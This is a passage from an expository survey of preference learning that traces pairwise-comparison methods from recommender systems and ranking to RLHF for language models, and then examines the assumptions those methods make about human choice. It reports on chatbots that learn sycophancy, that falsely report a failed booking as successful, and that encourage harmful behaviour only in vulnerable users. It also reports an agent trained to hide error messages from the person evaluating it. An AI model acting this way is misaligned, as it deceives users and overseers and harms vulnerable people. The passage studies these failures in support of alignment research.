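They proved that total regret grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, but halving the guaranteed average takes 16 times as many rounds. The proof assumes that the hidden values stay the same however long the program experiments on people. The 2009 experiments used only simulated users, who chose between rankings according to relevance labels in a Microsoft dataset. Yue, Broder and colleagues studied the version with a fixed list of options in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*.

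### The ranking loss

Joachims and Yue wanted rankings that suited a whole group. A shop or a film service wants a different ranking for each customer, and in 2009 a German group introduced a way to learn one from purchases or views. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, which stands for Bayesian personalized ranking, give each user $u$ a score $\hat x_{ui}$ for each item $i$. If the user has viewed item $i$ but not item $j$, the program counts this as a preference for $i$. It then minimizes

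$$-\sum_{(u,i,j)}\ln\sigma\big(\hat x_{ui}-\hat x_{uj}\big)+\lambda\lVert\Theta\rVert^2$$

where the last term keeps the model's parameters $\Theta$ small. The usual loss for a language model's reward model is

$$-\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The two formulas are the same except for the last term. The user in the first corresponds to the prompt in the second, and the viewed and unviewed items correspond to the chosen and rejected answers.

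That substitution matters when people disagree. Suppose Ana gives a thriller a score of 2 and a romance 0.5, and Ben gives them the reverse. The model predicts that Ana will choose the thriller 82% of the time and Ben 18%. If a program pools their choices, as developers usually do for chatbots, its best option is to score the films equally and predict 50% for both people, which is wrong for each. In tests on data from an online shop and Netflix's film rentals, Rendle's group found that even simple personalized methods beat the best possible single ranking for everyone by a wide margin. The program still learned each item's properties from everybody's behaviour.

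Rendle's group also made a bolder assumption than Joachims, who counted a link as rejected only if the person had probably seen it. The group assumed that a user prefers each item they have viewed to every item they haven't, including items they have never heard of. Under that assumption, the shop's records of 426,612 purchases by 10,000 customers, with 4,000 products on sale, yield as many as 1.7 billion comparisons. Stiennon's group needed thousands of hours of human work to collect about 65,000.

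The original data for the Netflix test contained ratings from one to five stars, but the researchers deleted the stars to study learning from behaviour alone. The program then had to predict which films a person would rate. Under the assumption, a film that somebody hated and gave one star counted as preferred to every film they had not rated.

Rendle's group was predicting behaviour, and its method did that well. The mathematics doesn't require a click to mean that an item was good for the person. A company makes that stronger assumption when it uses the prediction to decide what people see and counts more clicks as better service.

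### What people click and what they say they want

Alignment researchers objected to this step and looked for evidence against it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter. Its ranking algorithm at the time predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet, whether angrily or kindly, or lingering on it for at least two minutes.

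In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person, and the team also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. The participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Comparing the two sets rules out the possibility that the algorithm's timeline was angry because people had chosen to follow angry accounts.

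The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the scores followed a normal curve, the average tweet it chose would be angrier than about 68% of the newest ones. The political tweets it chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents.

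Overall, people said they slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less than the newest ones, by 0.18. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so stated preferences clearly conflicted with time spent only for political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline, using each person's answers to rank the same tweets. It contained less anger and partisanship, but mostly because the ranking removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want therefore doesn't solve every problem with clicks, since people may want to hear that they are right. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to rank, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm,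 so a platform with millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that readers would welcome.

The audit covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It does not show lasting harm. The researchers cite a separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on political polarization over a period of up to three months.

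### A recommender that changes its users

Surveys and clicks both measure preferences as they are now, but a recommender can also change them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this in a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented a person's preferences as a vector $u_t$ and an item as a vector $x_t$, and measured engagement as the dot product of the two. At every step, the simulated people chose among items by the logistic rule behind the Bradley–Terry model. Their preferences then drifted towards whatever they expected to see more of.

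The researchers compared a recommender that optimizes only for immediate engagement with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over time. They also evaluated the recommended items by the preferences people had at the start and by those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
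|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-term one, but the items people chose had no value when judged by their initial preferences. It had shifted almost everyone's preferences to a part of the range where people choose more predictably, which makes them easier to satisfy. The model of how people choose was correct throughout, so a program could infer people's preferences accurately at each step and still do something they would have objected to at the start.

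The penalty adds the other two standards to the goal:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\big[x_t\cdot u_t+\nu_1\,x_t\cdot u_0+\nu_2\,x_t\cdot u^{\text{rand}}_t\big]$$

Here $u_0$ is the starting preference, $u^{\text{rand}}_t$ is the preference under random recommendations, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much each counts. In simulation, the penalty kept people's preferences much closer to where they began. Outside a simulation, nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a neural network to predict them from 7,500 recorded sequences of recommendations and choices. A recommender trained with the penalty on this network's predictions did almost as well as one trained on the simulated people.

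Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that changing users' preferences would be rewarded, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how often real recommenders do this. The penalty is also too cautious, because it counts against the recommender even when someone moves away from both standards by discovering jazz through good recommendations.

### Surveys and longer horizons

Companies had used more than clicks to guide their recommenders. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) describes how builders changed real recommenders to promote diversity, fairness, well-being, time well spent or factual accuracy. In the common practice, which the paper calls values engineering, people label examples according to a stated value, and a program learns to recognize that value in new items. This is close to training a reward model, except that the labellers apply a named standard.

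Surveys are a more direct remedy, but Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe stated preferences, so engagement remains the main target. One proposal they describe is to use a few stated preferences to identify which kinds of behaviour to trust, and then learn from that behaviour. Another is to measure whether people return to a platform, on the theory that people return to what they value but may linger on something just because it gets their attention.

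Measuring satisfaction over months can show that sensational headlines drive people away, which counting today's clicks would miss. But a system trained on a long-term measure can also raise its score more by changing its users, as in the simulation. Whether a longer horizon helps therefore depends on what else limits the recommender.

Stray's group included researchers from Meta, Spotify and the BBC, several alignment researchers such as Hadfield-Menell, and Boutilier, whose work on recommendation lists had influenced APRIL. They argued that criticizing engagement is not enough, because an optimizer needs some goal to replace it. Better measurement can't settle their harder cases. One is whether a platform should refuse someone's request for dieting videos when it can infer that the person has an eating disorder and the videos are likely to harm them. Both clicks and survey answers would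 support showing the videos.

### Sycophancy before the thumbs-up button

Chatbots showed a related problem before any company had described training one on its users' ratings. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy, which means seeking people's approval in undesirable ways. All five praised an argument or poem more when the user claimed to like it. They often changed correct answers when the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%.

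To test whether people's choices had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons that Bai's group had collected from crowdworkers for Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 described how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were. A logistic model then used these differences to predict which reply the crowdworker chose. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

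Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply was chosen. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, and no feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points. The comparisons therefore rewarded both truthfulness and agreement with the user, and training could strengthen either. When the researchers selected answers with the preference model used to train Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The selected answers were more truthful when the researchers gave the same model a dialogue in which the user had explicitly asked for the truth. The model could evidently distinguish more truthful answers from less truthful ones, but its ordinary scores gave too little weight to the difference.

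### Training on users' ratings

Paying crowdworkers for feedback is expensive, but a chatbot's users give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what might happen if a company trained a chatbot on those ratings. They noted that recommender systems already learn from user feedback and face similar commercial pressure to please users. Micah Carroll and his co-author Anca Dragan had also worked on recommender systems, in the Twitter audit and the simulation of shifting preferences.

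A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so there is no rejected alternative to compare it with. The researchers therefore used KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from separate good and bad examples. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on ratings from simulated users.

In one setting, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. Within a few rounds, the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, people described a temptation such as drug use to a chatbot acting as a therapist. They gave good ratings for encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them.

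Few real users would reward such a therapist, so the team made only 2% of the simulated users easy to influence in this way. The model learned to recognize those users from information about them and encouraged only them, while giving everybody else sensible advice. A company that checked a random sample of conversations would find almost all of them fine. Training found individual users' weaknesses through personalization, which Rendle's group had used to respect individual tastes.

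The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in comparisons from standard safety datasets hardly reduced the harmful advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, though the model scored better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using GPT-4o-mini to discard harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk people out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

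Williams and colleagues simulated all their users and designed them to reward bad behaviour. The experiments therefore show what training on such ratings does to a chatbot, but not how many real people would give them. Retraining a chatbot repeatedly on real people's responses to therapy conversations would have been expensive and hard to justify ethically.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Less than six months later, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, provided some evidence from real users. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version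 the next day.

ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal but 2 points higher on users' ratings. If the ratings make up a quarter of the total weight, the honest answer scores 0.25 points higher overall. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores 0.5 points higher. Developers who test each new signal separately, at a low weight, might never see this reversal.

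Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, although they were mostly thinking of its tone. But the model did well on automatic tests, and a small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' preference over the testers' concerns and later called this "the wrong call". The same kind of approval had helped train the model, so using it again to help decide whether the model was ready could not reveal an error in that training.

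This is the clearest real-world case of chatbot users' ratings contributing to harm, but it is not a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no test with the ratings removed. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Recommender companies had turned to the same remedy, and its risks there apply to chatbots too.

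### Where does the pressure to agree come from?

The earlier studies had often treated agreement as a fault in itself, even when the user was right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a study from Meta, therefore counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. A language model did the grading and matched human judgments about 92% of the time. Smitha Milli, who had led the Twitter audit, was one of the researchers.

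They first looked at three collections of human choices. In Anthropic's data, people chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. That gap of 10.6 points compares with 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous models, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to study differences in values. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

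This weakens the explanation that people simply reward flattery, but a danger remains. A reward model trained mostly on conversations where the user is right could learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with users who are wrong. The results also depended on where the votes came from. When a user made an invalid moral claim, people in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

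Two newer practices, scoring with rubrics and using a language model as the judge, can also encourage inappropriate agreement. The researchers trained a small Llama model with GRPO, using scores from a language model whose rubrics rewarded values such as empathy and social harmony. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than with rubrics that de-emphasized those values. The researchers had chosen values they thought likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Replacing human raters with an automatic judge therefore doesn't necessarily remove the problem.

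The largest effect came after training, when putting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Chatbots that remember their users, as recommender systems do, may therefore flatter them more even without being trained on ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommended collecting judgments from more representative groups and checking, before training, that the data includes enough cases where a good answer disagrees with the user.

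### DPO in recommendation

The method has also moved in the other direction, with researchers using DPO to train language models as recommenders. The prompt lists what a person has bought or watched, the preferred answer is the item that person chose next, and the rejected answer is some other item. If we drop the last term of the loss from Rendle's group and replace the score $\hat x_{ui}$ with DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\rho)$, we get exactly the DPO loss. Recommender researchers are therefore using a formula their field already had, now with a much larger model, and they still make the old assumption if the rejected item is one the person never saw.

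DPO also limits change, but it discourages the recommender from moving far from its own starting point, whereas the penalty in Carroll and colleagues' simulation discourages it from shifting the user's preferences. A recommender could change very little in training and still change what somebody wants over a year of suggestions.

That penalty did come from safety research. Carroll's team, which included Stuart Russell and Hadfield-Menell, adapted it from work on preventing side effects, which are changes a machine makes to things its reward doesn't cover. Researchers in that field compare what the machine did with a baseline, such as what would have happened without it. In the simulation, the baseline was random recommendations. A company can train a recommender with DPO and leave this comparison out, and it would have a commercial reason to do so, because the penalty reduced the long-term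 recommender's engagement by about 30% in the simulation.

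## Which assumptions about human choice survived every move, and do they hold?

In the simulation of shifting preferences, the recommender had a correct model of how its users chose, because the same researchers wrote both the recommender and the simulated users. Outside a simulation, researchers have to guess how people choose, and most preference learning relies on five such assumptions. The assumption that people already have settled preferences when asked about them changed least as the method spread. Researchers kept, weakened or dropped the other four depending on the task.

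### The odds between two options never depend on a third

Luce's choice rule extends the Bradley–Terry model to longer lists. Because the model uses only score differences, the rule implies that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, and their standard counterexample is the red bus/blue bus problem.

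A commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. The bus company then adds blue buses that differ only in their paint. This gives the commuter no reason to drive less, so the chances should be 50% for the car and 25% for each colour of bus. But the formula keeps the car and the red bus at even odds, and the two buses at even odds, so it predicts one third for each of the three options.

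Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, point out that the blue-bus problem is common in text, because almost any answer can be reworded. Suppose 60% of people like short answers, 40% like long ones, and each question offers two short answers and one long one. The people who like short answers split their votes evenly, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The fitted model scores the long answer $\ln(4/3)=0.29$ higher than either short one, and training then favours the kind of answer that most people like less. If the same people compare one short answer with one long one, the short answer scores $\ln(3/2)=0.41$ higher.

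The researchers reproduced this with a small language model as the reward model and a single prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 stood in for the human labellers and chose answers written by GPT-4 over those written by GPT-3.5 about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of tests. When each choice was instead among three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, accuracy fell below 50%. The test was narrow, with one prompt and a simulated labeller, but the failure follows arithmetically from splitting the votes for GPT-4 among three answers.

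Ziegler's group asked contractors to pick the best of four continuations and fitted this formula, so near-duplicates among the four could have split the vote. Ouyang's group collected rankings but broke them into pairs, which avoids the problem. Xu and colleagues consider the flaw "not pronounced" when a reward model is fitted to pairs in the usual way. However, they found that inclusive learning, which uses the language model's own probabilities as scores, can fail even with pairs. If 60% of people prefer an idea that can be worded in 10 ways to one that can be worded in 100, the trained model expresses the preferred idea only 13% of the time. Long answers can be worded in more ways than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect inclusive learning to favour length.

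The simplest fix is to ask about pairs. Economists also use models that group similar options, so that the commuter first chooses between car and bus, then between bus colours. Thurstone's 1927 law already included a term for the correlation between two impressions, but the Bradley–Terry formula does not.

### A clip is worth the sum of its rewards

Christiano's and Sadigh's groups assumed in 2017 that people judge a clip by its total reward, and most later work in robotics followed them. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argued that people also consider where a clip starts and ends.

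Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination, 5 steps away. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will be evenly divided. Knox and colleagues instead proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far it falls short of the best possible driving:

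$$\text{regret}=V^*(\text{start})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(\text{end})\Big)$$

$V^*$ is the most reward the van could still earn from a given position, which is −5 at the start. Driving towards the destination loses 2 points and leaves 3 more to lose, so the regret is $-5-(-2-3)=0$. Driving away loses 2 and leaves 7 more to lose, so the regret is $-5-(-2-7)=4$. With regret in the logistic formula, the model predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip.

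When outcomes depend partly on chance, Knox and colleagues adjust the formula so that luck doesn't affect how it scores a decision. Buying a lottery ticket, for example, is a bad decision even if the ticket wins a large reward.

The researchers proved that unlimited choices based on regret always contain enough information to recover the best behaviour, while choices based on summed reward sometimes don't. If all clips are equally long, adding 2 points to every step changes no comparison, so a reward of −1 per step fits the choices as well as a reward of +1. But with a reward of +1 per step, a van will avoid its destination and drive forever.

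To see which model describes people better, the researchers taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game in which a van had to reach its destination without hitting a sheep, with points presented as dollars. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, 1,812 choices from 50 people remained. The regret model predicted these choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means that the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. The improvement was real but small, and neither model predicted individual choices well.

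With small training sets, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more choices to learn from, both always produced it. But the summed-reward model's results depended on a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected specifically to improve it. Without that batch, it produced worse driving than moving the van at random.

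Several of the same researchers then took the opposite approach and tried to change people's answers to fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports three main experiments with the delivery game, all designed to change how people answered without changing their goals.

- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each path's summed reward or its regret. About 40 people in each group saw one of these numbers or neither. Both numbers moved people's answers towards the matching model.
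- **Training.** Ten people per group learned to calculate one of the two quantities, or neither. Their answers also moved towards the model they had learned.
- **Rewording the question.** Nine people per group answered "Which path do you prefer?" or a more pointed question. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" produced a small but significant shift towards summed reward. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" produced no significant shift towards regret.

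Programs did not always learn better from answers that fit a model of choice more closely. People trained to use summed reward gave answers that fit the summed-reward model well, but a program learned a worse policy from those answers than from untrained people's. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of identifying the reward with that model. When trained participants moved to a different game, the summed-reward training carried over but the regret training did not, possibly because calculating regret had tired them.

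The groups were small, and every participant learned the true reward before answering. A company hiring labellers usually has no true reward to teach. Rewording the question doesn't require a true reward and is the easiest of the three methods to apply, but its effects were the weakest and hardest to predict. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to steer people towards a third model significantly moved them towards regret instead.

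Chatbot training largely avoids this issue because a whole answer gets a single score. The issue would return if people compared long conversations or tasks with many steps.

### One score can stand for many people

Thurstone pooled his judges' answers on the condition that the group was not unusually split, but developers of language models pooled their own judges' answers without checking for such splits. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the pooled scores mean without that check.

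Suppose 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other two. But a program that fits scores to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, with no record of who made them, puts B highest at 0.53, with A at 0 and C at −0.99.

| Comparison | People who choose the first answer | Prediction of the pooled model |
|---|---|---|
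| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

No three scores can reproduce all three percentages. The fit instead matches the total of each answer's two percentages. A's total, for example, is 110 in both columns. B has the highest total, so it gets the highest score, and the model wrongly predicts that most people prefer B to A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in general that, with unlimited data, the pooled scores rank options by their Borda count, which is the average share of people who prefer an option to each of its rivals. B's average is 72.5%, A's is 55% and C's is 22.5%. Borda counting is an old voting rule with well-known weaknesses. One is that a losing option can change which option wins. Everybody ranks C below B, but without C the program would score A above B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found a similar reversal in simulated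 training, where adding a third option moved nearly all of a policy's probability away from the majority's favourite.

Another weakness is that people can gain by lying. If the 55% claimed to rank B last, B's average would fall to 45% and A would win. Labellers who knew how a company used their answers could influence its model this way.

B may still be the better choice. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 45% rank A last, so someone looking for a compromise would pick B. But the developers never made that decision. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every way of training on preferences contains some rule for combining people's wishes, whether or not anyone chose it.

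Comparisons also don't record how strongly people care. Siththaranjan's group describes a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. For the minority, that information may decide whether they can attend. A chatbot trained on everyone's pooled choices learns to leave it out. The group proved that no algorithm can reliably recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a mild preference and a desperate one look the same in the data. Pooling does rank options by average benefit when people's differences act like random noise of the same kind on every option.

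Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. They tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data without giving the model the standard each labeller had used. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. One version of the new method did so 32% of the time when it used average scores, but only 13% of the time when it ranked answers by nearly their lowest plausible score. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. Scoring answers cautiously in this way can reduce harm, but it can't give different people different answers.

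The fix in *Jackpot!* is a maximal lottery, which chooses at random among options, with probabilities set so that no other choice would beat it by majority. In the example above, it would always pick A. The lottery is the solution to the two-player game that Christiano had proposed on Arbital.

Personalized recommender systems and the exoskeleton studies mostly avoided the problem by giving each person separate scores.

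### People know what they want before anyone asks

Thurstone assumed that a judge's impressions of an item vary from moment to moment around a fixed position on the scale. Economists who infer preferences from purchases likewise assume that the preference existed before the purchase. Every community that adopted the method kept some version of this assumption, even though recommender systems can change what their users want.

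The delivery-game experiments are evidence against this assumption. The wording of the question changed people's answers even though the paths and rewards were the same. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* also describes earlier studies in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. The paper concludes that such answers are closer to survey responses than to observations of something fixed.

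*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often at the moment of choosing. Those preferences change as people learn, reflect or adapt to what is available. Some changes are deliberate, as when somebody practises an art form to appreciate it more. A reward model trained on that person's earlier choices would treat the new taste as an error.

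The data also does not show how deeply a person holds a preference. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that RLHF treats a moral commitment and a passing taste the same way.

One way to handle changing preferences is to aim for what people would want if they were better informed. This works if their preferences change only because they learn new facts about the world or about their own wishes. It gives no clear target when the values themselves change, since both the old and the new values may be well informed. Collecting new answers keeps the model up to date, but *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that when a system satisfies people's current preferences, their approval looks the same whether the system respected their choices or shaped what they came to want.

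### The judge can see what matters

Thurstone's judges could see the whole handwriting specimen, but the people evaluating OpenAI's simulated robot hand saw only a camera image, which misled them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general theory of the failures that occur when evaluators see only part of what they are judging.

In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and a person reads the log afterwards. The agent can add a command that hides error messages, so if a program is missing from the log, the person can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping the installation is worth 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a hidden failure −10. A trusting person who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values the log with the missing program at −1 and prefers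 it to the visible error. Training on that choice teaches the agent to hide errors. A suspicious person who puts the chance at 60% values the same log at −6 and prefers the visible error, so training on their choice doesn't reward hiding it.

In general, training rewards how good a run of behaviour looks:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[G(s')\mid \text{what the person saw}\big]$$

Here $G$ is the true value of a run, $s$ is what happened, and $s'$ ranges over everything the person thinks might have happened. Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy trained on appearances can go wrong compared with the truly best policy.

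- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy looks better to the person, who overestimates it more on average.
- **Overjustification:** the person underestimates the policy less, but it achieves less. An agent whose successful work leaves no trace in the log might print pages of detail that nobody wants, to prove that it did the job.

They proved that if the same events always look the same to the person, a policy that looks best but isn't must do at least one of these. The result assumes unlimited data and a person who reasons sensibly about what they see, so it doesn't depend on carelessness. It also applies to DPO.

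The proposed repair is to tell the program what the person could see and what they would have believed. In four small tests with simulated people, ordinary training never found the best policy, while the adjusted method found it in three, one of which the researchers attributed to luck. In the test where the adjusted method failed, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had been ready to hide errors. The person's choices therefore could not show how much they minded the agent being ready to hide errors, and even a perfect model of their beliefs could not supply that information.

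Even in simpler cases, somebody has to know what each labeller believes. Lang and colleagues suggest adding some expensive judgments by people who can see everything, or letting people question the system about what they can't see. Questioning the system requires it to answer truthfully, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

### Are preferences the wrong target?

Besides criticising the formulas, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a preference records only that one thing is better than another, not why, so it gives little guidance in a new situation. Some values may also have no common scale. In their example, a person who must choose between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom may be unable to rank the two. A single score can't represent that, as with the unranked treatments in the cancer simulation. People's mistakes are also hard to interpret,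 because behaviour alone doesn't show whether someone is pursuing a goal imperfectly or pursuing the opposite goal and failing.

They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on these standards. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds the objection that current methods still treat preferences as uniform and unchanging.

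A crude model of choice can still train useful systems. InstructGPT's labellers preferred its answers to GPT-3's, although its method makes nearly every assumption criticized here. The delivery game suggests one reason. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers the case where people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by summed reward. The program then learns how much worse each action is than the best available one, and mistakes this for the reward. The best actions score zero and all others score less, so if the program has learned these numbers correctly, a policy that maximizes their total still chooses well.

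Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of this reply. They think reward learning can suit narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another. Gans (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from economics in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. In his model, RLHF helps when the goal is stable and correctly specified, but building fixed priorities into a system makes it less flexible when goals vary or remain uncertain.

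The strength of the reply depends on which assumption fails. More data made up for the wrong choice model in the delivery game, but it doesn't help with pooling or hidden information, because the proofs about Borda counts and deceptive inflation already assume unlimited data. Those failures are also easy to miss when the people who judge the finished system resemble the labellers and see no more than they did.

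Role-based standards would also need somebody to judge whether an answer meets the standard of a good assistant, and that judge may disagree with others or miss a hidden error. The question would change from "Which do you prefer?" to "Which better meets this standard?" The delivery-game experiments suggest that such a change can affect the answers, though not always in the intended direction. Stating the standard also gives people something to debate, which a pooled score does not.

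The table shows how far each community relied on the five assumptions.

| Assumption | Psychology and statistics | Control | Search and recommendation | Robotics | Alignment, 2017–2018 | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only score differences matter | Yes; Thurstone allowed for similarity | Often a margin rule instead | Mostly | Yes, from 2017 | Yes, plus 10% random errors | Yes |
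| Clips are judged by summed reward | Does not arise | No, one score per trial | No, one score per item | Mostly | Yes | No, one score per answer |
| One score fits many people | Only if the group is not split | No, one user at a time | In search; not in personalized systems | Rarely | One user in theory, several labellers in practice | Yes |
| Preferences are stable and already exist | Stable on average | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
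| The judge sees what matters | Yes, usually correctly | Partly; engineers set safety limits separately | Often, even before the user opens the item | Yes | Yes, but researchers recorded failures | Mostly |

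## How did the test of success change from one community to the next?

A wrong assumption about people does most harm when nobody notices it, and whether anyone notices depends on how researchers test the resulting policy. A test can reveal that a policy is exploiting the reward model's mistakes only if it measures the policy by a standard independent of that model. Researchers who worked with simulated robots or industrial controllers usually had such a standard, while recommender companies and chatbot developers often did not.

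### Scoring against a hidden reward

Christiano's group hid the Atari score from the learning system and used it to grade the result. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, turned this practice into a benchmark with two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. For the walking robots, their measure is

$$\text{normalized return}=\frac{\text{true reward earned after training on comparisons}}{\text{true reward earned after training on the true reward}}$$

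If a robot trained on comparisons earns 600 points and one trained on the true reward earns 800, the first robot's normalized return is 0.75. For the arm tasks, the measure was how often the robot succeeded.

Simulated labellers answer all the questions. Earlier researchers had used labellers that never made a mistake. Lee and colleagues considered this unrealistic, so they built five flawed or more cautious ones to compare with the perfect one.

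- **Oracle** always picks the clip with the higher true reward.
- **Stoc** chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, so it errs most often when two clips are close.
- **Mistake** gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- **Skip** declines to compare two clips if neither is any good.
- **Equal** calls a tie when the rewards are similar.
- **Myopic** gives more weight to the end of a clip. A reward 20 steps before the end counts only 12% as much as one in the final step.

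Training the reward model to be less certain of each label, a standard remedy for wrong answers, did not help. But on the four-legged robot, ties and skipped questions led to better results than the oracle's forced choices. Lee and colleagues could find this out quickly because a program can answer thousands of questions in moments.

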